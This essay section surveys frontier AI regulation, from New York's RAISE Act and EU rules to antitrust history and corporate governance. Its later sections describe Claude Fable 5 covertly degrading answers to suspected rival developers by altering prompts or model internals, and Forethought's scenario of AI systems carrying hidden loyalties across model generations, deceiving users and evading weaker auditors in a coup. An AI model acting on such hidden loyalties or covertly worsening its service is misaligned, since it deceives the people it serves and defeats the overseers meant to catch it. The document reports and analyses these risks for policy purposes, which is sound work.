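New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators first used a compute threshold together with a training cost of $100 million, then adopted California's definitions. The main duties are also similar to California's, although New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

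The most important difference is the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining whole companies. It can also fill in details without waiting for the legislature, which makes the law easier to keep current but gives companies another body to lobby.

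### Europe's model rules and platform audits

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its failures could spread widely through the economy or society. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation.

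The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models. Most leading American developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's August revenue rate, 3 per cent would be almost $2 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began.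 It is too early to say how strict enforcement will be.

The EU Digital Services Act has a longer record, though legislators wrote it for social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, so a threshold based on users can cover an AI product that did not exist when legislators set the threshold.

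A designated service must assess the risks it creates for society every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. It chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. To limit the harm this can do, the law bars the auditor from accepting a fee that depends on the result, selling the company related services around the time of the audit, or staying for more than ten years in a row. The company can cut confidential passages from the public version but must send the full report to the Commission. METR cannot share its findings at Anthropic as fully. If the audit finds faults, the company has a month to say what it will change or why it refuses.

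The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission imposed its first fine in December 2025, €120 million against the social network X, partly for misleading users about verified accounts and obstructing researchers' access to data. The fine came two years after the Commission opened the case, long enough for an AI company to release several generations of models.

### Three developers, a merger and a break-up

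An invented example shows how these thresholds apply when the market changes. A closed developer has revenue of $30 billion, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a chatbot whose search service has 60 million monthly users in the EU. A small company has revenue of $50 million and rich investors, and publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A university publishes an open model trained with 10²⁴ operations.

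| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | All duties, with penalties | Systemic-risk duties | Yearly audit, once designated |
| Small open-weight company | Basic report, incident reports and truthful statements, without civil penalties | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| University | None | At most, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | None |
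| First two after a merger | All duties for both models | Systemic-risk duties for both models | Yearly audit, as before |
| Closed developer after splitting equally in three | All duties for each part that trains a frontier model | Systemic-risk duties for each part that offers such a model | None, if each part has 20 million users |

California's law exempts the university only because its models fall below the compute threshold. The statute has no exception for academic work, and large research universities take in far more than the $500 million annual revenue threshold from fees, grants and hospitals. If one of them trained a model above the compute threshold, it would apparently owe the same duties as OpenAI. New York's law should give much the same results from January.

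The merger makes the open model subject to California's full duties, even if the small company survives as a subsidiary, because the statute adds up the revenue of companies under common control. When the closed developer splits, each part still has about $10 billion in revenue, so each must produce its own frameworks and reports. Developers in this revenue range therefore have these duties under any market structure. Neither the merger nor the split changes the university's position.

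These duties are less reliable near the threshold. A developer with $1.2 billion in revenue could split into three companies with $400 million each, and all three would drop to the lower tier as long as they were not under common ownership. The user threshold is easier to escape because the Commission counts each service separately. The three new search services would avoid the audit even though they had as many users in total as the original service.

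The example also shows that SB 53's duties stop growing at $500 million. A company just above that line owes the same reports as one a thousand times larger and faces the same maximum penalty. The EU's percentage fines grow with the company. But none of these laws imposes an extra duty on the merged company for controlling two of the world's best models, so they do not address the additional power a merger creates.

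### Models that somebody else modifies

Critics of thresholds object that the most dangerous version of an open-weight model may be one modified later by someone the law does not cover.

SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run and later modifications together, but it applies only to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet its threshold. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars is probably not covered. The Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act are more explicit, generally treating whoever modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a third is 10²⁶. Removing the model's safeguards might take 10²¹, a hundred-thousandth as much.

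Lowering the threshold enough to include such small changes would also cover thousands of harmless projects. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, could create a similar problem. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification. If a court treated modification as training, it might conclude that a university laboratory had become a frontier developer by adapting someone else's model.

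It would be better to require the original developer to try cheap modifications before release, such as removing the safeguards or retraining the model on dangerous material. This works less well against a rich company that adds major new abilities later, though a threshold for modifiers, like the EU's, can cover some of those cases.

Neither approach helps much once dangerous models no longer require a frontier developer's resources. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest strengthening vital infrastructure against attack, and warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. California's legislature also conceded in SB 53 that models that come from smaller companies or lag behind the frontier may one day need another law. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones at hacking, so that day may be close. Thresholds therefore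 need other defences alongside them, but the objection is no reason to exempt the companies that create the most capable models.

### What three federal bills would let a regulator do

Congress has three serious proposals for frontier AI, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects.

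| Power | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Independent organisations test | Independent organisations test | Government evaluators inside companies test |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and government can block it |
| Pace of development | No specific power | No specific power | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities and require human oversight |

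The FRONTIER Act gives the regulator the least power because it sets no binding federal safety standards, but its July version had the most finely graded duties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose incidents. Large developers would also need an outside body to certify that they followed their chosen framework, and only very large ones would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. These duties come closer than SB 53's to increasing continuously as a company grows.

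Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as American law does with medicines. Howard's objection to licensing applies more strongly to this bill than to the others. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the administration already regularly prevents releases, on unspecified criteria. A statute could at least make the criteria public.

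The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover models like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face intrusion. CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what Karpf wants. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties. With this much power in one department, companies would need a reliable way to appeal.

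It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures, including most requirements for companies, would not take effect for 18 months.

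## Access, licensing and separation duties for dominant firms

Laws with thresholds specify what a large AI company must test and report, but they contain few rules on how it must treat customers and competitors who depend on it. Governments faced this problem long before in railways, telephone networks and electricity supply, where companies had few or no rivals. They used five main tools: equal treatment of customers, price controls, compulsory licensing of technology, separation of business lines, and a publicly owned alternative.

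In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) apply most of these tools to AI. They call rules about market structure "an essential complement" to rules about harms such as bias. They want governments to act in advance, because competition lawsuits usually come after the damage and AI companies gain political influence while governments wait.

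### Separation and equal treatment

A railway that also owns coal mines can charge rival mines more, or leave their coal waiting at the station. In 1906 the US Congress tried to prevent this by forbidding railways to carry most goods in which they had an interest. Narechania and Sitaraman would similarly separate cloud computing from AI models and applications, so that a data centre's owner would have no AI model of its own to favour. Google is an obvious candidate for separation because it rents computing power to Anthropic while competing with it.

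Narechania and Sitaraman favor separation because it is easy to enforce. An official only has to establish whether a company is in a forbidden business, without judging how it behaves there. But a separation rule can leave gaps, as the railway law did. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railway could carry a mining company's coal even if the railway owned shares in that company. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, so a rule for AI would have to cover investments as well as subsidiaries. Separation would also lose some benefits of integration. Google designs its chips and models together, and its advertising profits pay for research that a separated laboratory would have to fund some other way.

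Equal treatment is a milder duty than separation. A company may keep both businesses, but it must serve everyone on the same published terms. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest this duty for chip makers while chips are scarce, for clouds, and for the models on which other firms build applications. They consider it second best, because a company can favour its own business in many subtle ways and customers may be afraid to report a supplier they can't do without. Even a separated cloud company would need a duty of this kind, since it could still turn customers away or charge them ruinous prices.

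When chips are scarce, offering all buyers equal terms does not determine who gets the chips. If Nvidia sold every chip at a single open auction, it would treat all bidders alike, but the richest would probably get most of them.

Narechania and Sitaraman also want to make it easier to switch AI providers. American telephone companies must let departing customers keep their numbers. Similarly, a common technical interface could let a business replace one company's AI model with another's without rewriting its software.

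They doubt that open-source AI makes these duties unnecessary. "Open" covers a wide range of releases, and some licences forbid using a model to challenge its maker. Open models still run on chips and clouds that a few companies control, and those companies can profit from what others release openly. Amazon, for example, launched a database service modelled on the open-source product MongoDB and competed with its creators. A dominant company can also use openness to strengthen its own position, as Google did with Android.

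They thought open models might quickly fall behind the closed ones that big companies build into their other products, but that has not happened so far. Two years later, the best open models trail by only a few months. Their examples are also a little one-sided. They point out that Linux, the open-source operating system, never seriously challenged Windows on personal computers. However, Linux runs most of the world's cloud servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of those servers, which supports the argument that open software can still leave power with big companies.

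### AT&T keeps its monopoly but opens its patents

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) offers the best evidence on what these tools achieve, because the US government tried one on it in 1956 and another in 1984. In the 1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, controlled 85 per cent of the country's local telephone facilities and nearly all the long-distance ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of telephone equipment.

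The government sued AT&T in 1949 to split off Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, lobbied against the split. The case ended in January 1956 with a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents, so it had a reason to keep inventing.

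Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used citations to measure how much other inventors built on the free patents. An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even when it costs nothing to use, so citations give a rough count of later inventions. The study compared 4,533 of Bell's patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields, with as many citations by 1949. Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups at about the same rate. Citations to Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, when the terms of the settlement were already taking shape, and over about five years they ran 17 per cent above the expected level.

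Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32 per cent, while those of larger and older companies rose by about 6 per cent. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had the right to use the patents, did not cite them more often. This is fairly convincing evidence that the decree caused the increase.

But the decree did not increase innovation in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to design a better telephone, but Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. In fields such as electronics, where Bell supplied technology but did not control access to customers, newcomers had a chance to compete.

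An order to license AI models would probably have similarly uneven effects. A hospital software company could do a lot with a leading model's weights, because it already has customers and needs only modest compute. A company that wanted to train a better model would still need a huge number of chips. The order would also have to cover fairly new models to be of much use, since companies could already download something better than a year-old model for free. But newer, more capable models are more dangerous to release to everyone, so the government might have to choose who could have the weights.

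### The 1984 break-up

Competitors kept complaining that AT&T shut them out, and the government sued again in 1974. This time it won a break-up, which took effect on 1 January 1984. The local telephone companies left AT&T and became seven regional firms. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that patenting in the fields where Bell had been active rose by 19 per cent compared with similar fields (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent). Patenting by the Bell companies fell by about 24 per cent, though they produced no fewer of the most important inventions. The Bell companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58 per cent in 1986.

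Regulators had spent decades trying milder remedies, including the free patents, so these results support breaking up a company that controls its competitors' route to customers. But separation may not be the only cause, because the decree imposed equal access at the same time. The same economists found that oil-related patents rose by about 15 per cent after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, but two cases are a small sample.

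The telephone network had an obvious bottleneck, the wire to each customer's house, which a court could put in a separate company. In AI, five companies own most of the world's compute, so a developer treated badly by one may be able to rent from another. Separation would therefore probably achieve less in AI than it did when AT&T was broken up in 1984, unless the cloud companies behaved alike. A break-up also may not be permanent. One of the seven regional companies created in 1984 bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

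### Paying a company to build

AT&T had little reason to cut its research after 1956, partly because regulators controlled its prices. They let it charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set percentage on its capital, which included its buildings, cables and machines. Watzinger and colleagues report that the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed what is wrong with this method. Suppose investors require a return of *r* on their money, while the regulator allows the company a return of *s*. If the company has capital of *K*, its profit beyond what investors require is

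(s − r) × K

If *s* is higher than *r*, the company can increase this profit by using more capital, even when a cheaper method would serve customers just as well.

In a hypothetical example that ignores wear and tear, an AI company with a regulated rate of return can supply the same service from either of two data centres. Its investors require a return of 10 per cent, and the regulator allows 12 per cent.

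| | Smaller data centre | Larger data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Yearly running costs | $4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| True yearly cost, with capital at 10% | $5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| What customers pay, with capital at 12% | $5.2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Profit beyond what investors require | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |

The company prefers the larger data centre because it doubles the extra profit. Customers pay $700 million more each year, of which $200 million goes to the company and $500 million is waste.

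Economists found mixed evidence for this effect in American electric utilities, and a regulator can refuse to count wasteful spending. But waste would be hard to identify in AI, where nobody knows how much compute the next model will need. The company would also have a reason to own its chips instead of renting them, because rent is a running cost and earns no return. Too much capital in a telephone company mostly leads to higher bills, but in an AI company it means more compute, which gives frontier developers much of their power. Price regulation of this kind could therefore concentrate power further, and it would work against any attempt to slow the race.

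Averch and Johnson's result already matters for data centres. Many American electricity companies earn a regulated return on what they build, which gives them a reason to favour new power stations and lines for AI companies. Households may have to help pay for these if the expected demand never arrives.

Since the 1980s many regulators have preferred to cap prices directly, as Britain did with British Telecom in 1984. A company under a price cap keeps what it saves, so it has no reason to overbuild. But it can also save money by making the product worse. An AI company could charge the same for each answer while using a smaller model or letting it reason for less time, and customers might not notice.

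In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to Narechania and Sitaraman. They argue that any leading model soon faces cheap imitators, which limit how long its maker can overcharge. They consider some profit at the frontier useful because it rewards companies for expensive research. Even experts disagree about which research will work, so they think a regulator that set prices and quality would probably discourage good investments. They advise doing nothing about monopoly power in AI, at least for now.

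This is a good argument against setting the price of AI models, but a weak one against requiring equal treatment or separation. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave aside chips and cloud computing, and agree that those markets look more concentrated. They also imagine a future in which four AI companies have very thin profit margins, revenue of $10 trillion each, and immense power. If that is possible, price controls would do little to reduce concentrated power, because prices would already be low.

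### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), by economists who studied the 1984 break-up, warns that breaking up a company can be enormously costly. It says competition policy therefore often relies on rules of conduct, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act.

The act imposes duties on *gatekeepers*, companies that run services through which many businesses reach their customers. The law presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it meets size thresholds and has offered a listed type of service to at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running. By mid-2024 the European Commission had designated seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

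A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals' or use its business customers' private data to compete with them. It needs users' consent to combine their personal data from different services. It must let users change default apps and let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or 20 per cent for repeated violations. The Commission can also order a break-up if a company systematically breaks the rules.

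The first fines came in April 2025. Apple had to pay €500 million, about half a day of its revenue, for restricting what app developers could tell their customers. Meta had to pay €200 million for making users accept personalised advertising or pay a fee.

The act has changed how these companies behave. Apple now allows other companies' app stores on iPhones in the EU, and new phones prompt their owners to choose a browser. Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France, though from a low level. But Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and blamed the act's requirement that its products work with those of other companies.

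The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to AI mainly through older products. It covers search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud services, but not AI models themselves. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. It is also considering whether AI chatbots qualify for access to some of Google's search data. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the act. Cloud services are the part of the AI supply chain that Narechania and Sitaraman most want to regulate.

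A stand-alone chatbot does not fit easily into the service categories of the EU's Digital Markets Act. Even if the Commission treats ChatGPT's search feature as a search engine, the presumption that OpenAI is a gatekeeper cannot apply before 2028, because it requires three years above 45 million monthly EU users and the feature passed that number only in 2025. The Commission can designate OpenAI sooner after a market investigation.

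### When the customer is also a rival

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 provided a good test of equal treatment. Anthropic also published a 319-page account of the model's tests and safeguards. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which quotes the account, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's help to people who seemed to be building frontier language models, without telling them, by methods such as changing their prompts or altering the model's internal workings. Suspected attempts to distil the model instead triggered a visible switch to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

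赵 reports in *被骂翻了！Anthropic认错*, citing *WIRED*, that Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of customer organisations. The limits still drew a furious reaction. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models, called them "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment". Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect pointed out that outside safety evaluators might also get worse answers without knowing it.

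Anthropic apologised two days later. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that making a visible safeguard robust takes longer because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic still restricts requests that look like frontier model development, but it no longer hides this and now visibly routes them to Opus 4.8. In the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards, and notes that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse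 and that the serious mistake was hiding the refusals.

The covert version would fail any equal-treatment rule, because two customers could pay the same price for what they both believed was the same model and one would get worse answers. The visible version is harder to judge. A railway can refuse explosives if it refuses them from everyone, but Anthropic uses its own unrestricted models to build their successors. If faster AI development is the danger, Anthropic's use adds to it too. A regulator could ask the company to publish the safeguards it considers adequate, then require it to serve any rival that an outside examiner found to have them. Anthropic could still refuse developers who lacked those safeguards.

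Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a dominant company may block distillation. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. These methods protect the company's investment and may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but they also close a route by which developers with little compute have been catching up.

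The episode supports Narechania and Sitaraman's worry about enforcement, because critics learned of the covert limits from Anthropic's own document rather than by noticing bad answers. Separation, their preferred remedy, would not have helped, because Anthropic's customers were competing with its main business and there was no second business to split off. A duty confined to dominant firms probably would not have applied, since customers could go to OpenAI or Google. But those companies also restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, so a developer refused by one company could not count on the others.

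### Public AI and nationalisation

A public alternative gives customers another supplier without taking anything from private companies. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a publicly owned cloud, which would offer researchers affordable compute and put some pressure on private prices. They warn that a government that only rents capacity from the big cloud companies and passes it on would strengthen those companies. Switzerland has gone further than most countries. In 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on a public supercomputer.

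Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would achieve much at the frontier, where private investors already spend enormous sums and Meta has reportedly offered engineers $100 million each. But they support a state laboratory to pursue a goal that private companies neglect. The price of chips is a reason to keep its aim modest. A rich country could afford to rent 10,000 leading chips for about $630 million a year at November 2026 prices, but they would provide far too little compute to compete with OpenAI.

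As with Konwinski's research commons, somebody would have to decide who may use a public cloud, and officials could favour loyal universities or refuse a critic. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud owned jointly by universities, non-profits and the government, which would make it harder for any one of them to shut somebody out. Researchers who are refused access could also pay to use a private cloud, as long as private suppliers remain.

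Nationalising every frontier developer would remove that alternative. It might end racing between domestic companies, and no shareholder would profit from a hasty release. But the state would then control the most capable models as well as the army and the police, and Forethought's objections to a single Western project would apply in full.

The United States nationalised the telephone network of AT&T, a dominant technology company, in August 1918, during the First World War, and returned it a year later. The postmaster general left AT&T's managers in charge and raised prices. Public control gave the government the final say over decisions, but it gave customers no new way to contest them.

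A government that owns an industry may also be reluctant to police it. The US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power while also regulating the safety of power plants, until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants stayed outside the new regulator's control. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, the government-owned Rocky Flats plant near Denver, to investigate environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty.

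## Checks on the people and governments that control AI companies

Market remedies govern how a company treats its customers and rivals. They do little to restrain a chief executive who controls what the company's AI systems do, or a government that controls the company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how company or government leaders could use advanced AI to take over a country.

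### Coups that need no soldiers

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow to act and avoided using force. Lawmakers got into the chamber and voted the decree down within three hours. A president with AI soldiers would not have needed the cooperation that Hadshar sees as the main limit on power.

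An AI workforce could end up loyal only to whoever runs the institution it works for, even if nobody plotted this. A company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because ethical limits would slow them down. A head of state could insist that the army's robots obey him because he commands the army. If war were looming, the army might deploy them before anyone had decided what they should do when his orders broke the law.

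An AI system could also appear to serve the army or the civil service while being secretly loyal to someone else, which is one of the dangers of a single Western project. The three researchers worry most about executives of a leading developer. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, few people would be able to notice tampering, and one generation of models could pass a hidden loyalty to the next long before an army tested the product. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their aims, though the deception was crude and easy to detect.

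A few people might also have exclusive access to the best AI. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and those months could become an enormous lead once AI speeds up AI research. A handful of executives or officials would then have much better strategic advice and hacking ability than anyone who wanted to stop them. They could also plant hidden loyalties in AI models that auditors with weaker AI would miss.

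All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. The researchers do not assume a particular number of developers, but they think the risk is significantly higher if there is only one. Some of their main safeguards depend on market structure more than others.

| Safeguard | With one developer | With several developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems must follow the law and refuse to help with a power grab | Works if outsiders can test the systems | Works, but a leader may pick the developer with the weakest rules |
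| Several people approve and review sensitive work on models | Works until the company's leaders abolish it | The same, within each company |
| Many officers share command of military AI | Works | Works |
| Outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties | Weak if the developer's AI is far ahead of the auditors' | Stronger, because auditors can use rivals' models |
| The army buys AI from independent suppliers | Impossible | Works |
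| Legislators, auditors and others get access to the best models | Probably needs a law | Competition for customers gives developers a reason to share |

Having several AI developers helps most against hidden loyalties in AI systems. If an army buys from three suppliers and one has corrupted its systems, the forces using the other two suppliers' systems can resist. This protection fails if all three suppliers used the same developer's model to design their products. Four AI companies had a similar shared weakness in 2026, when they all relied on the same careless tester.

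The researchers also weigh the danger of a coup against the danger of giving terrorists or hostile states the same tools. They would publish AI that is good at general strategy, give hacking ability first to people who secure critical systems, and keep weapons design under the supervision of several government bodies. Their proposal gives some support to Baker's preference for spreading AI widely, but not for every ability.

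A leader on the way to seizing power could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought concedes this, but expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who would not try without an easy chance. It adds that some safeguards cannot be removed without another party's consent. For instance, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

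OpenAI's board has used its power to dismiss a chief executive. In 2023 a charity's board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on that board. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of compute. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

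The directors had full legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had almost no support from the people the company needed and gave the staff very little explanation. A law firm's review later concluded that they had acted within their authority, that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. The employees' revolt saved a chief executive, but employees could use the same power to restrain one. The revolt would have been much less of a threat to OpenAI if AI could have done the employees' jobs.

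In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce the law on charities, could have gone to court to stop this but let it proceed on conditions. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company but kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

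When OpenAI restructured, the foundation could remove the company's directors, but nearly everyone on the foundation's board, including Altman, was also one of those directors. The conditions of the restructuring therefore required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The committee is not known to have halted a release. The attorneys general are a more independent check, since voters elect them and OpenAI cannot dismiss them, but they oversee thousands of other charities and have few staff who understand AI.

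Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to the independent trustees of the imagined monopoly. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors. The trust is designed to let them appoint and remove a majority of the directors, who can dismiss Amodei. They have appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but are not known to have removed any.

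Unlike the trustees in the example, Anthropic's trustees are not entirely safe from the shareholders. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic presented this provision as a precaution in case an untried arrangement went wrong. Shareholders would be most tempted to use it after the trustees had blocked something very profitable, and a sale of shares to the public will bring in many investors who don't particularly care about Anthropic's mission. Even if the shareholders left the trust's powers unchanged, trustees who dismissed a popular chief executive could face the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board.

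### What employees may report

Directors and trustees can act only on what somebody tells them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised after the news site Vox published the terms, and OpenAI dropped them.

California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company who can investigate it. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and, each month, tell the person who made a report what they are doing about it. Employees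 who suffer retaliation can sue.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on general employment law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. Forethought's researchers point out that planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system may not be illegal. Someone who discovered one might have to show that it could lead to the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, even if the real danger was that it would help somebody take power without violence.

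Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the EU AI Act, including contractors and job applicants. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of serious dangers to public safety even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to take these rights away.

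These laws become less useful as AI replaces staff, because fewer people can notice wrongdoing. Forethought suggests designing AI systems to alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. That could deter an opportunist, but a system with a hidden loyalty would not send the alert, and an oversensitive one would send its overseers too many false alarms.

### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

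Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon in 2026 shows what a government can do to a company that refuses it. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it even for offensive hacking, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

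In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

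On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was essential.

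Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

### What the courts did

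Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March, within a month of the ban. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

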